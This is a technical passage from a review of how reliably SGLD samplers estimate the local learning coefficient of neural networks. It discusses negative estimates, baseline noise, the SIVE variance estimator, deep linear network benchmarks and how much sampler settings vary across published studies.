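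Weight decay leaves the trained weights above the minimum of the plain loss, even when training has converged. The optimizer minimizes the loss plus a penalty $\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$, so it stops where the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel. Lau and colleagues trained some of their ResNets this way and then sampled on the cross-entropy without the penalty. For example, if a weight's best value is 1, in a direction of curvature 1, and α = 0.01, the penalty holds the weight 0.02 short of that value. At nβ ≈ 4,600, roughly the value in those runs, the direction contributes −0.38 to the estimate once the chain settles. The chains in those runs were too short to settle in such a direction, which limits the error.

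On a quadratic loss, an easy fix is to include the penalty's gradient in each sampling step but record only the plain loss. The draws then spread evenly around w*, and the contribution is 0.49. Recording the penalty as well would add curvature to every flat direction, so directions that should contribute nothing would start to contribute. Dropout, label smoothing and data augmentation create the same mismatch if training uses them and sampling does not.

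Sampling on different data can also move the minimum, unless the two losses share their minima. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* argues on this basis that it can estimate the LLC of its gridworld agents under settings other than those they trained on, because changing the discount rate or the mix of starting states changes the regret but not the best policies.

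An estimate can come out negative even when the training and evaluation data come from the same distribution. For a regular model with $d$ parameters trained on 50,000 examples, an estimate that uses a million fresh examples and β = 1/log n comes out at about −0.26$d$, when the right answer is 0.5$d$. The trained weights are as close to the population minimum as 50,000 examples can bring them, but the larger nβ makes the estimate sensitive to much smaller differences in loss.

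### Noise in the baseline

The other cause is noise in the baseline loss, which can make an estimate negative wherever the weights are. A baseline computed from only a few batches is noisy, and the estimator multiplies that noise by nβ (see the previous section). If the code uses a single batch of 500 and the loss has a standard deviation of 1 between examples, the estimate has a standard error of about 3,200 at nβ ≈ 72,400. For a true LLC of 100, nearly half of all estimates would then be negative. At nβ = 30, the standard error is only 1.3.

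Computing the baseline on the full dataset removes this error, but each sampled loss still comes from a batch and has noise of the same size. Averaging over 5,000 independent batches reduces the noise from 3,200 to about 46, which is still large for an LLC of 100. The noise cancels if the recorded draws cover whole passes through the data, because the baseline and the average sampled loss then include every example equally often.

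A more general fix is to evaluate every batch at both the sampled weights and w*, and average the differences in loss. This takes one extra forward pass per batch. Hard batches have high loss at both points, so most of the noise cancels. In a model that matches its data, the variance of the difference for one example is about twice the excess loss. For an LLC of 100 at nβ ≈ 72,400, this reduces the noise per draw from 3,200 to about 170.

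Baseline noise is easy to recognise, because recomputing the baseline on other batches changes the estimate a lot and often flips its sign. If the cause is a slope at w*, the estimate stays negative each time the baseline is recomputed.

### What the remedies cost

When a chain moves to lower loss, Lau and colleagues suggest a smaller step size, a shorter chain or a larger γ, but warn that the first two risk exploring too little. Their general advice for problematic chains is to take smaller steps over a longer chain and keep γ low. The two recommendations conflict on chain length, and which one works depends on why the estimate is negative.

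If the step size is so large that the chain jumps out of its basin, smaller steps cure the problem, and the longer chain makes up for the slower exploration. If w* lies on a slope, smaller steps over a longer chain just lead more reliably to λ − nβΔL. A shorter chain does no better. For a chain that has barely moved, the expected estimate is

$$\hat\lambda \approx \tfrac14\, n\beta\,\varepsilon\, T\left(\mathrm{tr}(H) - n\beta\,\lVert g\rVert^2\right),$$

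where $T$ is the number of steps. Cutting ε or $T$ shrinks the estimate and leaves its sign alone, much as raising γ does. Both remedies can turn an alarming −3,000 into a −3 that looks like sampling noise.

If the loss still slopes downward at w*, the fix is to train further on the loss that the sampler uses, until nβΔL is small compared with λ. Before sampling, a user can run gradient descent from w* on the full dataset with a small learning rate and measure how far the loss falls. The error in the estimate is at least nβ times that fall. However, further training changes the weights, so they are no longer the checkpoint that the user wanted to study. For a checkpoint in the middle of training there may be no good fix, because the LLC is defined at a local minimum and the checkpoint is not one.

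Another fix is to use the lowest loss that the chain records as the baseline. This guarantees a positive estimate but underestimates the LLC in high dimensions, because the sampled losses cluster around their mean and almost never come near the loss at the minimum. For an LLC of 100, nβ times the excess loss has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so the lowest of a thousand independent draws is still around 70, and the estimate would be about 30.

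### A single dead unit

Tuning does not fix every negative estimate. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) ran the devinterp sampler on a small transformer that had learned modular addition. The estimate was 116.7 ± 2.2 for the whole model and 147 ± 2 for one of its feed-forward blocks, both with an $\hat R$ of 0.99. Shirodkar then restricted the sampler to the weights of one dead unit, a hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights have both collapsed, so that it contributes nothing to the output. The estimate was negative, and no calibration setting gave a converged value.

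The correct coefficient for such a unit is positive but small. Shirodkar's own method moves the weights along a dead direction and measures how quickly the model's output distribution starts to change. It gives a coefficient of 1/6 for that direction. At nβ = 30, a ΔL of 0.006 would be enough to cancel that, but would be too small to notice in an estimate of 147. Shirodkar attributes the failure to the sampler's limited resolution.

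A more specific reason may be weight decay, which can hold a unit at zero even when reviving it would slightly lower the plain loss. In that case the dead unit is not at a minimum of the loss being sampled, and no choice of ε or γ would make the estimate positive. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

The two converged estimates also seem inconsistent, because the estimate for a single block is higher than the one for the whole model. On a quadratic loss with the same settings, fixing some of the weights cannot raise the estimate. Either the settings differed or at least one of the two estimates is wrong, and the error bars and $\hat R$ are not enough to tell which.

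### Estimating from the variance instead

The gamma distribution from the first section offers a way to avoid the baseline altogether. For a pure power law, nβ times the excess loss has variance λ as well as mean λ, so

$$\lambda \approx (n\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[L_n(w)\big].$$

Adding a constant to every loss leaves the variance unchanged, so the estimate doesn't depend on the loss at w*. Cai credits this estimator to Toru Imai, who proved in 2019 that it converges to the learning coefficient under the usual assumptions when β is proportional to 1/log n.

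Imai's version needs the loss on the full dataset at every draw. With batch losses, the noise between batches adds to the variance, and the formula multiplies it by (nβ)². Cai's estimator, SIVE, therefore evaluates each sampled set of weights on $N$ fresh batches that aren't used to update the chain. The $N$ losses differ only because of batch noise, so SIVE uses their spread to estimate how much noise remains in their average, and subtracts that amount from the variance across draws. Cai proves that the result is unbiased for the variance of the true loss along the path the chain took, but the proof doesn't establish that the chain sampled the right distribution.

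He tested it on the losses $u^2$ and $u^2v^2$, which both have a true coefficient of ½. He added a hidden constant to each loss and Gaussian noise to each evaluation, with nβ = 10,000 and 64 evaluations per draw.

| Estimator | $u^2$ | $u^2v^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, true minimum as baseline | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Mean loss, lowest recorded loss as baseline | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 6.8 | 6.7 |
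| Variance, corrected (SIVE) | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Noise pulls the lowest recorded loss about 0.001 below the true minimum, which becomes an error of about 10 when multiplied by 10,000. Noise contributes 6.25 to the uncorrected variance. SIVE's results are close to the correct values at these settings, which are 0.55 for $u^2$ with this step size and 0.42 for $u^2v^2$ with an ideal sampler.

These tests show that the noise correction works in one and two dimensions, with exact gradients and noise of constant size, but not how the method behaves when the LLC is large. As the LLC grows, the sampling error of a variance grows faster than the sampling error of a mean. For an LLC of 100 and 90 independent draws, the standard error is about 1 for the usual estimator and about 15 for the variance. The variance would need roughly 200 times as many draws to match the usual estimator's precision.

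A strong pull also reduces the variance more than the usual estimate. A quadratic direction at its minimum contributes $p/2$ to the usual estimate but only $p^2/2$ to the variance. At nβ = 30 and γ = 200, a direction of curvature 1 contributes 0.065 to the usual estimate and 0.0085 to the variance.

The more serious problem occurs on a slope. For a purely linear loss, Cai shows that the variance estimate is $+(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2/\gamma$, equal in size to the usual estimate but opposite in sign. After one epoch of MNIST training, the usual estimate was −3,161 and SIVE gave 1,385. Neither number is an LLC, but the positive one could be mistaken for one. Cai acknowledges this and presents SIVE at such checkpoints as a diagnostic that depends on the scale of the pull.

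Cai's network results support his claim. SIVE's value at epoch 40 rises from 65 to 840 as the Gaussian pull becomes eight times wider. In all five networks at the main width, SIVE falls until about epoch 40 and then rises, while the uncorrected variance keeps falling. Across four widths, the late rise appears in 19 of 20 cases. When Cai removed the part of the loss explained by the gradient at the checkpoint, the rise remained in only 3 of those 19 cases, so much of the pattern may come from the slope there.

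The SIVE correction also takes a lot of compute. The MNIST test used 512 evaluation batches of 64 images at every step, or nearly 33,000 images. Evaluating all 60,000 training images would take less than twice as much compute and leave no batch noise to subtract. SIVE makes more sense for datasets too large to evaluate in full at every step, but nobody has yet tested it on one.

### Why clipping or deleting doesn't help

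SIVE can also give negative estimates, because it subtracts one noisy number from another. Cai warns that replacing negative results with zero biases the average upward, especially when $N$ is small. This also happens with the usual estimator, and deleting negative runs biases the average at least as much.

The size and direction of the bias depend on the cause. If baseline noise has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the true LLC is 100, the average over many runs with separate baselines is still 100. Setting the negative estimates to zero raises that average to about 450, and deleting them raises it to about 840.

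Now suppose there is no noise, but a group of networks that all have an LLC of 100 stopped training at heights ΔL spread evenly between 0 and 0.002. At nβ ≈ 72,400, about 30% of the estimates are negative. The average is 28 if the user keeps all the estimates, 35 if they clip the negative ones to zero and 50 if they delete them. Nearly all the estimates remaining after deletion are too low, because the error that pushed some estimates below zero also lowered the others.

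Dropping failed estimates can also change which networks a study describes. Shirodkar compared SGLD estimates on 18 checkpoints with a complexity measure that takes less compute, and dropped seven checkpoints for a negative estimate or an $\hat R$ above 1.1. Four of the seven came from networks trained without weight decay that had not yet begun to compress. The reported rank correlation of 0.66 therefore describes only the 11 checkpoints that passed both checks.

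In Cai's MNIST networks, the estimate changed sign at about epoch 9, but its error didn't change abruptly there. The training loss fell from 0.070 at epoch 40 to 0.016 at epoch 100, so the loss at epoch 40 was still well above what further training could reach. The estimate at epoch 40 is positive, at 253, but it contains the same subtraction that gave −3,161 at epoch 1.

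## How accurate are the estimates where the true value is known?

The errors described so far come from calculations on simple losses, where one can work out what the sampler should return. Measuring the error of the whole procedure on a large network requires a network whose LLC is known exactly. Deep linear networks are the largest family of such networks.

### Why deep linear networks?

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of matrices $W_1, \dots, W_N$. It can compute only linear functions, but its loss is highly degenerate because many choices of these matrices have the same product. For example, inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers changes the weights but not the output.

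In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of linear networks of any depth. It gives the global learning coefficient, which is the lowest LLC among all the weights that fit the target perfectly. If all $N$ layers have width $d$ and the target matrix has rank $r$, the formula simplifies to

$$\lambda = \frac{r(2d-r)}{2} + \frac{N+1}{4N}(d-r)^2 + \frac{a(N-a)}{4N},$$

where $a$ is the remainder after dividing $d-r$ by $N$.

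With width 3 and a target of rank 1, a single layer has nine parameters and no degeneracy, and the formula gives a λ of 4.5, half the parameter count. Two layers have 18 parameters, but the three terms are 2.5, 1.5 and 0, so λ falls to 4 and the model is slightly simpler.

### The first large test

According to Furman and Lau, earlier evidence showed that the SGLD estimator recovered the true value only for two-dimensional toy models. Lau and colleagues then tested it on random deep linear networks. They drew each weight from a standard normal distribution and reduced each layer to a random rank with probability one half. The network itself generated the data, without noise, so the starting weights were an exact minimum.

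| Parameters (approximate) | Hidden layers | Widths | Runs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 54 |

The estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely across the whole range, including when the sampler started from weights found by 50,000 steps of ordinary training. This is the best evidence that the estimator can work at scale, since the code does not use Aoyagi's formula.

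However, some runs are missing because their chains diverged at the step size used for their size class, and Lau and colleagues say that computing resources also limited the number of runs. Their compute estimate covers 600 experiments including failures, which would fit 100 per class. If so, 46 of the largest runs are missing, and the paper doesn't say how many of them diverged. The 54 that remain may be the networks for which the shared step size happened not to cause divergence.

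The reference values in this comparison may also be too low, because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among the perfect fits, while Lau and colleagues started the sampler at a random one. They write that they don't expect the values to differ much but aren't certain. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the formula gives only a lower bound in this test.

The gap between the local and global coefficients is easy to calculate when one layer has reduced rank and all the others are invertible. Small changes to the reduced layer can then produce any small change in the product, so each of the product's $d^2$ entries is a separate constraint, and the LLC is $d^2/2$. If the width is 100 and the reduced layer has rank 50, the LLC is 5,000, while the global coefficient is about 4,690 for two layers and 4,440 for ten. An estimator that returned the global value at such a point would match the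 reference exactly but be 6% too low for two layers and 11% too low for ten.

### Two checks on nonlinear networks

There is no formula for the true value in networks with ReLU activations, so Lau and colleagues used two indirect checks. One was the comparison with MALA described earlier, where the SGLD estimates agreed with those from MALA, which uses full gradients, and took much less time, especially on large datasets. However, neither method gives a true value. MALA removes the errors from batches and step size, but both samplers started at the same weights with the same step size, so a chain too short for one would probably be too short for the other.

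The estimates also stayed the same when Lau and colleagues multiplied one layer by a constant α and divided the adjacent layer by α, using a hand-set preconditioner. The preconditioner makes this test weaker than it looks. If each layer's step size scales with the square of that layer's factor, the rescaled chain takes exactly the same steps as the original, apart from the pull toward w*. The algebra then guarantees the result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the code is correct.

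The preconditioner cancels the effect of rescaling on everything except the pull toward the starting point. At α = 100, the pull acts as if γ were 10,000 times larger on the enlarged layer and 10,000 times smaller on the shrunken one. Estimates that stay constant over eight orders of magnitude therefore suggest that γ was close to zero or that the code also rescaled γ.

Anyone who reproduces the test from the paper should also check the preconditioner. The appendix reverses the step sizes, giving the larger one to the layer that the rescaling shrank, and it leaves the noise unscaled. The formula in Furman and Lau scales the noise correctly.

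### A benchmark with exact local values

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, that fixes the problem with the reference values. It uses a result by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi, who showed how to compute the LLC at any perfect fit from the ranks of the layers and of all products of consecutive layers.

For example, with two layers of width 3 and a target of rank 1, the LLC is 4 if both layers have rank 1, and 4.5 if the first layer has rank 1 and the second is invertible. Both networks can compute the same function, so a sampler that captures the local geometry has to give different estimates for them.

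The benchmark uses two kinds of starting weights:

- **Special points** are the most degenerate perfect fits. Every layer has the same rank as the target, and the LLC equals the global coefficient, so Aoyagi's formula applies even to networks with 100 million parameters.
- **Generic points** come from layers with randomly chosen ranks, and are less degenerate on average. Finding the LLC means solving a series of integer optimization problems. The number of problems grows quickly with the network, which limits these tests to about 10,000 parameters.

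Hitchcock and Hoogland build each network from matrices of zeros and ones that have the right ranks, then mix the coordinates of each layer with random invertible matrices, which changes the weights but not the LLC. They keep the singular values of the mixing matrices between 0.61 and 1.65 to keep the calculations stable.

They generated 100 learning problems and ran one chain on each. The other settings, including γ = 1 and nβ ≈ 72,400, match those Lau and colleagues used for large networks. They measured each sampler's relative error, $(\lambda - \hat\lambda)/\lambda$, at a range of step sizes. This error is positive when the estimate is too low. They also recorded the share of runs that ended in NaN and how often the estimates ranked two networks correctly.

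The estimator uses the loss of a single batch at the starting weights as its baseline, and the data are described as having noisy labels. For a network of width 1,000 with noise of variance 1 in each output, the baseline would have a standard error of about 145,000 after multiplying by nβ, compared with an LLC of about 373,000 for a ten-layer network of that width with a target of rank 250. Unless the noise was small, part of the scatter between runs comes from the baseline rather than the sampler.

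### How the five samplers compare

Besides plain SGLD, Hitchcock and Hoogland tested four variants. RMSPropSGLD divides each parameter's step size by a running average of the size of its gradients. AdamSGLD does the same and also averages the gradient itself over recent steps. SGHMC adds friction and momentum, which keeps the weights moving in the same direction for a while. SGNHT adjusts the friction as it runs to keep the weights' kinetic energy at the right level.

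| Sampler | Special points, small networks | Generic points, small networks | Special points, large networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low, with wide scatter | Accurate | Close to zero error only where many runs end in NaN |
| RMSPropSGLD | Roughly right, sometimes slightly high | Too high, with little scatter | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes |
| AdamSGLD | Roughly right, sometimes slightly high | Too high, with little scatter | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes |
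| SGHMC | Roughly right | Roughly right, with less scatter | More sensitive to the step size |
| SGNHT | Roughly right | Roughly right, with less scatter | More sensitive to the step size |

On the large networks, every sampler reached an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant share of the SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. The average is a poor measure of SGLD's accuracy because it leaves out the networks on which SGLD failed, and a user with a single network doesn't know whether theirs is one of them.

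On small networks, a larger step size didn't correct SGLD's underestimates at special points either, and mostly produced more failed runs. This fits the earlier calculation that the most degenerate directions need the longest chains. Even perfect sampling would give somewhat low estimates at special points, because the multiplicity $m$ in the volume law is above 1 there. This lowers the expected estimate by roughly $(m-1)/\log(n\beta)$, or 0.09 for each extra unit of $m$ at these settings, which is far too little to explain a visible error in a coefficient in the hundreds.

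The ranking of the samplers depends on network size. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall on the small networks. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD had no clear advantage at 100,000 parameters, a clear one at 1 million and 10 million, and a smaller one at 100 million. The comparison at generic points didn't include large networks, so nobody knows whether the preconditioned samplers still overestimate at such points when the network is large. Real networks may well sit at generic points, so a user who switches to RMSPropSGLD may replace an underestimate with an overestimate.

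RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD also ranked networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes, and the ranking became reliable at smaller step sizes than the values did. An estimator that finds the same fraction of every network's LLC still ranks them correctly. However, ranking these networks is an easy test because most of their true LLCs are far apart. Widths in the 10-million class run from 500 to 2,000, so the true LLCs range from about 66,000 to 1.9 million. The LLCs of two checkpoints of one network usually differ by much less.

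### What preconditioning does

Plain SGLD uses the same step size in every direction, whatever the curvature. A preconditioned sampler adapts its steps to the gradients, so a chain of the same length can equilibrate over a wider range of curvatures.

It does this for individual parameters, though, while the steep and gentle directions of a loss usually combine many parameters. The benchmark's random mixing spreads every direction over many weights, so a parameter-by-parameter correction should help little. Much of the result probably comes instead from dividing by the typical gradient, which automatically adjusts the step size to each network. This helps because each size class uses a single step size for networks of very different depth and width.

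Preconditioning also limits how far the loss can push a weight in one step. In RMSPropSGLD the running average includes the current gradient with weight $1-b$, where $b$ controls how long the average remembers. The loss can therefore never move a parameter by more than

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, n\beta}{2\sqrt{1-b}}$$

in one step, however steep it is. With $b = 0.99$ that is $5\varepsilon n\beta$. Plain SGLD has no such limit.

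Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates at generic points. One possible cause is that the benchmark's pseudocode omits a correction term. When the step size depends on the weights, the update needs this term to keep the chain from spending too much time where its steps are small. RMSPropSGLD takes small steps where gradients are large, so without the term it would spend too much time at higher losses and return too high an estimate.

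The size of the error depends on how quickly the running average reacts. For a loss with one parameter and an average that follows the current gradient instantly, the stationary density is proportional to the size of the gradient times the intended density. The estimate is then exactly 1 for both $w^2$, whose true LLC is ½, and $w^4$, whose true LLC is ¼. The error disappears when the average is so long that it barely changes, and real settings lie between these two cases.

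If this explanation is right, the good results at special points may come from two errors that partly cancel, since the chain explores degenerate directions slowly, which lowers the estimate there. The error should also be smaller on language data, where noise between batches dominates the gradients and keeps the running average steady. Nobody has tested either prediction. A user can check for the problem by raising $b$ and seeing whether the estimate falls.

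### Silent and visible failures

Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD partly because its failures are easy to notice. Above a certain step size, its estimates on deep linear networks jump to orders of magnitude above half the parameter count, the highest possible LLC, and the loss trace shows large spikes. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its loss traces look normal when the step size is already too large, so a user who doesn't know the true value would miss the problem.

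They then compared SGLD and RMSPropSGLD on a language model. They trained a transformer with four attention layers and no feed-forward layers for 75,000 steps on the Pile, a large public text dataset. At checkpoints throughout training, they estimated the LLC of individual attention heads with step sizes of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003.

For the head shown, the second in the third layer, RMSPropSGLD's curves over training stayed similar across a wider range of step sizes than SGLD's, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned NaN, whereas SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without obvious warning.

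The true value isn't known in this experiment, so "inaccurate" means that the curves changed with the step size. Consistent curves are necessary for accuracy but don't guarantee it, because the estimates could have the same bias at every step size. The experiment also covers only one head in one small model, which is weak evidence for a general recommendation.

On the deep linear networks, by contrast, SGLD failed visibly, and many runs ended in NaN. This is probably because a deep linear network's loss grows so steeply that a chain soon overflows once it leaves the valley, while a transformer's cross-entropy grows slowly enough for the chain to keep returning finite numbers. Someone who learned on deep linear networks to trust SGLD unless it visibly fails would therefore be wrong to do the same on transformers.

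### Why theory doesn't vouch for the sampler

The benchmarks matter because no theorem guarantees that SGLD samples correctly from such losses. The earliest divergence result that Hitchcock and Hoogland collect is from 1996, when Gareth Roberts and Richard Tweedie showed that the full-gradient version fails to converge for a class of polynomial losses with degenerate critical points. In 2011 Martin Hutzenthaler and colleagues proved a more general divergence result for gradients that grow faster than linearly.

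The positive results rely on assumptions that rule this out. Many require the gradient to change at a bounded rate everywhere. Others, such as the analysis by Yee Whye Teh and colleagues (2016), require a function $V$ with bounded second derivatives that stays above a fixed multiple of the squared gradient. Such a $V$ grows at most quadratically, so the gradient can grow at most linearly. In a two-layer linear network, the gradient grows like the cube of the distance from the origin, and in deeper networks it grows even faster. The assumptions hold only for a single layer, which has no degenerate minima.

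The estimates are nevertheless good near the minimum. As suggested earlier, this may be because the chains stop long before they reach the region where they would diverge, but that argument is only heuristic. Restricting the theory to a bounded region would avoid the growth problem, but the theory then wouldn't cover the experiments, because the Gaussian pull doesn't impose a hard boundary. Hitchcock and Hoogland say that what determines the region a chain effectively samples is a central open question. They also list modified samplers designed to prevent divergence, but their benchmark doesn't include them.

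A chain can also go wrong even with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies dynamics that start at a point of zero loss, in the limit as the temperature goes to zero. The noise moves the weights along the set of perfect fits. The results suggest that the weights drift from less degenerate parts of that set to more degenerate ones and don't come back.

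The loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ from the first section illustrates the mechanism. It is zero on both axes, and the LLC is ½ on the $w_2$-axis and ¼ on the $w_1$-axis. Suppose the chain starts on the $w_2$-axis at a distance $R$ from the origin. The weight $w_1$ fluctuates quickly around zero, and nβ times the loss averages ½ at every point along the axis. Because the loss is proportional to $w_2^4$, the average force on $w_2$ is $-2/w_2$, which points toward the origin and grows without limit as the chain approaches it. Once there, the chain moves onto the $w_1$-axis and stays, and the estimate falls from ½ to ¼.

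With a weak pull, SGLD takes about $R^2/\varepsilon$ steps on average to do this. At $R = 0.3$, that is 4.5 million steps at the step size of $2\times10^{-8}$ used for the largest deep linear networks, but only 1,800 at the $5\times10^{-5}$ used in some transformer work. A pull strength γ above $8/R^2$ (about 89 here) can keep the chain near its starting point for a long time.

A chain that moves to a more degenerate point nearby is still sampling its target distribution correctly. The error comes from violating the estimator's theoretical assumption that no equally good point near w* is more degenerate than w*. In deep linear networks, generic points can lie near special ones, so a longer chain might give a worse estimate of the LLC at the point the user chose. In the benchmark, SGLD was accurate at generic points, which suggests that its chains were too short for this to matter.

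Larsson presents these dynamics as a candidate limit. He proves that a mathematical description of the dynamics converges on each part of the set, but he doesn't prove that the paths converge, and he gives only a heuristic argument for how the dynamics move from one part to the next. The result also assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, but the noise in batch gradients isn't.

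### How far do deep linear networks represent other networks?

Deep linear networks lack some kinds of degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that their LLCs always equal half the codimension, the number of independent constraints that define the set of perfect fits near a point. For other models, half the codimension is only an upper bound. The simplest example is the loss $w^4$, which has one constraint, $w = 0$, but an LLC of ¼ rather than ½. In earlier sections, directions like this one equilibrated most slowly and were worst affected by a strong pull, so a sampler could pass every test on deep linear networks and still fail on models that have such directions.

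The benchmark networks are also unusually easy to sample. The mixing matrices keep the nonzero singular values of every layer between 0.37 and 2.7, so the networks lack the very wide spread of curvatures that makes it hard to choose a step size. The starting weights are exact minima by construction, which removes the most common cause of negative estimates. Both benchmarks used γ = 1 and nβ of thousands or more. Their accuracy is not direct evidence of accuracy at nβ = 30 and γ = 200, where even a perfect sampler would miss most of the contribution from directions in which the loss rises slowly.

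Exact values for other models fill part of this gap. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* gives an algorithm that finds the LLC of any two-parameter model whose loss behaves like a polynomial near the minimum. The algorithm builds on a geometric method called the Newton polygon. In this method, each term $x^p y^q$ of the polynomial contributes the point $(p, q)$ and the region above and to the right of it. If the diagonal $p = q$ enters the convex hull of these regions at $(\delta, \delta)$, the LLC is $1/\delta$.

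For $x^2 + y^4$, the exponents give the points (2, 0) and (0, 4). The diagonal meets the line between them at (4/3, 4/3), and the LLC is the reciprocal, ¾. For $x^2y^4$, the diagonal enters the Newton polyhedron at (4, 4), so the LLC is ¼. Both match the values in the first section.

The method can give the wrong answer in some coordinates. For $(x+y)^2$ it gives 1, although the loss depends on only one combination of the weights and the LLC is ½. Changing variables fixes this, but the search for a suitable change doesn't always end. The new algorithm identifies the cases where the search would run forever and handles them separately.

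The paper offers its exact values as a ground truth for calibrating samplers, and two-parameter models can contain the degeneracies that deep linear networks lack. But their coefficients are tiny, and a single draw has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt\lambda$, which is 200% for an LLC of ¼ and 0.3% for an LLC of 100,000. Small models therefore need many independent draws before a bias becomes visible. They also can't be used to test how a sampler performs with thousands of directions at once.

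In *Symmetries and Singularities*, Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) derive exact LLC values for a model closer to a transformer. They take an attention layer in a model that processes graphs and train only its query and key matrices to reproduce the attention pattern of a teacher with the same architecture. The output depends only on the product of the two matrices, as in a two-layer linear network. They prove that the loss near the teacher's solution has the same LLC as the corresponding matrix factorization problem. The proof assumes that every change in the product visibly changes the attention probabilities, which users would have to check on their own data.

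If the query and key matrices are $d \times k$ and the teacher's product has the full rank $k$, the LLC is $(2dk - k^2)/2$. A head the size of those in Hitchcock and Hoogland's transformer, with $d = 256$ and $k = 32$, has 16,384 query and key weights and an LLC of 7,680. If the teacher's product has rank 16, Aoyagi's formula gives 5,856 at the most degenerate solution. An estimator that works on attention heads should be able to distinguish these two cases when the model includes the softmax and cross-entropy loss, which deep linear networks leave out.

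## What can be concluded from an estimate when the true value is unknown?

Nobody knows the true LLC of a ResNet or a language model, so researchers can't tune the sampler against it. They choose settings by looking at stability, loss traces and plateaus, and end up with very different ones. The table lists settings from published experiments, including two papers not yet discussed. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) estimates LLCs for several kinds of small network. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) estimates them for the attention heads, feed-forward blocks and layers of a language model, using strings of brackets as data.

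The last column applies each row's settings to the imaginary network from earlier sections, which has ten directions at each of the curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01 and a true LLC of 15. The calculation assumes a quadratic loss, exact gradients, and no burn-in where the study doesn't state one. The nβ values for the ResNet and MNIST rows assume β = 1/log n on the full training set.

| Study and model | ε | γ | nβ | Chains | Steps | Discarded | Estimate (truth 15) |
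|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, small deep linear networks | 5×10⁻⁷ | 1 | 8,700 | not stated | 10,000 | 90% | 12.3 |
| Lau and colleagues, largest deep linear networks | 2×10⁻⁸ | 1 | 72,400 | not stated | 50,000 | 90% | 12.7 |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 | 2×10⁻⁷ | 1 | 4,600 | not stated | 2,500–3,000 | 90% | 9.9 |
| Lau and colleagues, MNIST network | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 5,450 | 4 | 400 | not stated | diverges |
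| Lau and colleagues, language model | 10⁻³ | 100 | 21.7, if n = 100 | 20 | 200 | not stated | 11.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, language model | 10⁻³ | 200 | 30 | 4 | 200 | none | 24.0 |
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* | 5×10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 30 | 8 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 10.4 |
| Lakkapragada, modular addition | 3×10⁻³ | 5 | not stated | not stated | 500 | not stated | depends on nβ |
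| Lakkapragada, autoencoders | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | not stated | not stated | 2,000 | not stated | depends on nβ |
| *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, one head | 2.5×10⁻⁵ | 0.012 | 1.77 | 2 | 160 | none | 1.4 |
| The same paper, full model | 5×10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.77 | 2 | 210 | none | 0.4 |

The step sizes differ by a factor of 150,000, the localization strengths by 20,000 and the nβ values by about 40,000. Estimates for the imaginary network range from 0.4 to 24, and in one row its chains diverge. The studies chose their settings for other networks, so these results don't discredit them. But the results do mean that a setting that worked in one paper may fail on the next network, and that an LLC of 20 in one paper and 40 in another can't be used to tell which network is more complex.

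The same symbol can also mean different things. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses SGLD to estimate how much each training example influences a model's predictions. It chose ε = 0.001, β = 1,000 and γ = 5,000 by narrowing the range of settings to match the known LLC of a deep linear network, then picking the combination that agreed best with retraining the network without each example. These values give εγ = 5, which makes the pull toward w* unstable by itself in the SGLD update from the first section, so the paper's sampler presumably scales something differently. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* prints an update whose pull is half as strong as its definition of the local posterior implies. This discrepancy hardly matters at γ = 0.01 but would matter at γ = 200.

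### Do relative comparisons avoid the problem?

The usual defence of these estimates is that only relative changes matter. Lau and colleagues say that for many models they find it useful to compare estimates between models with a shared context, changing one factor and holding everything else constant. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the same advice after training one model and varying only the sampler settings. At every step size tested, the final estimate had a log-linear relationship with γ. The paper concludes that comparing estimates with theoretical values is complicated, and that the settings must stay constant when comparing estimates with each other.

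It attributes the relationship to the volume of parameters, which grows exponentially as the sampler becomes less localized. The quadratic formula suggests a more specific explanation. Suppose a network's curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with $k$ directions for every factor of ten. Raising γ tenfold then raises the break-even curvature γ/(nβ) tenfold and lowers the estimate by $k/2$, so the estimate falls linearly with log γ. The curve flattens only once the break-even curvature drops below the smallest curvature. If no part of the curve is flat, the sweep gives no grounds for treating any of its γ values as the right one.

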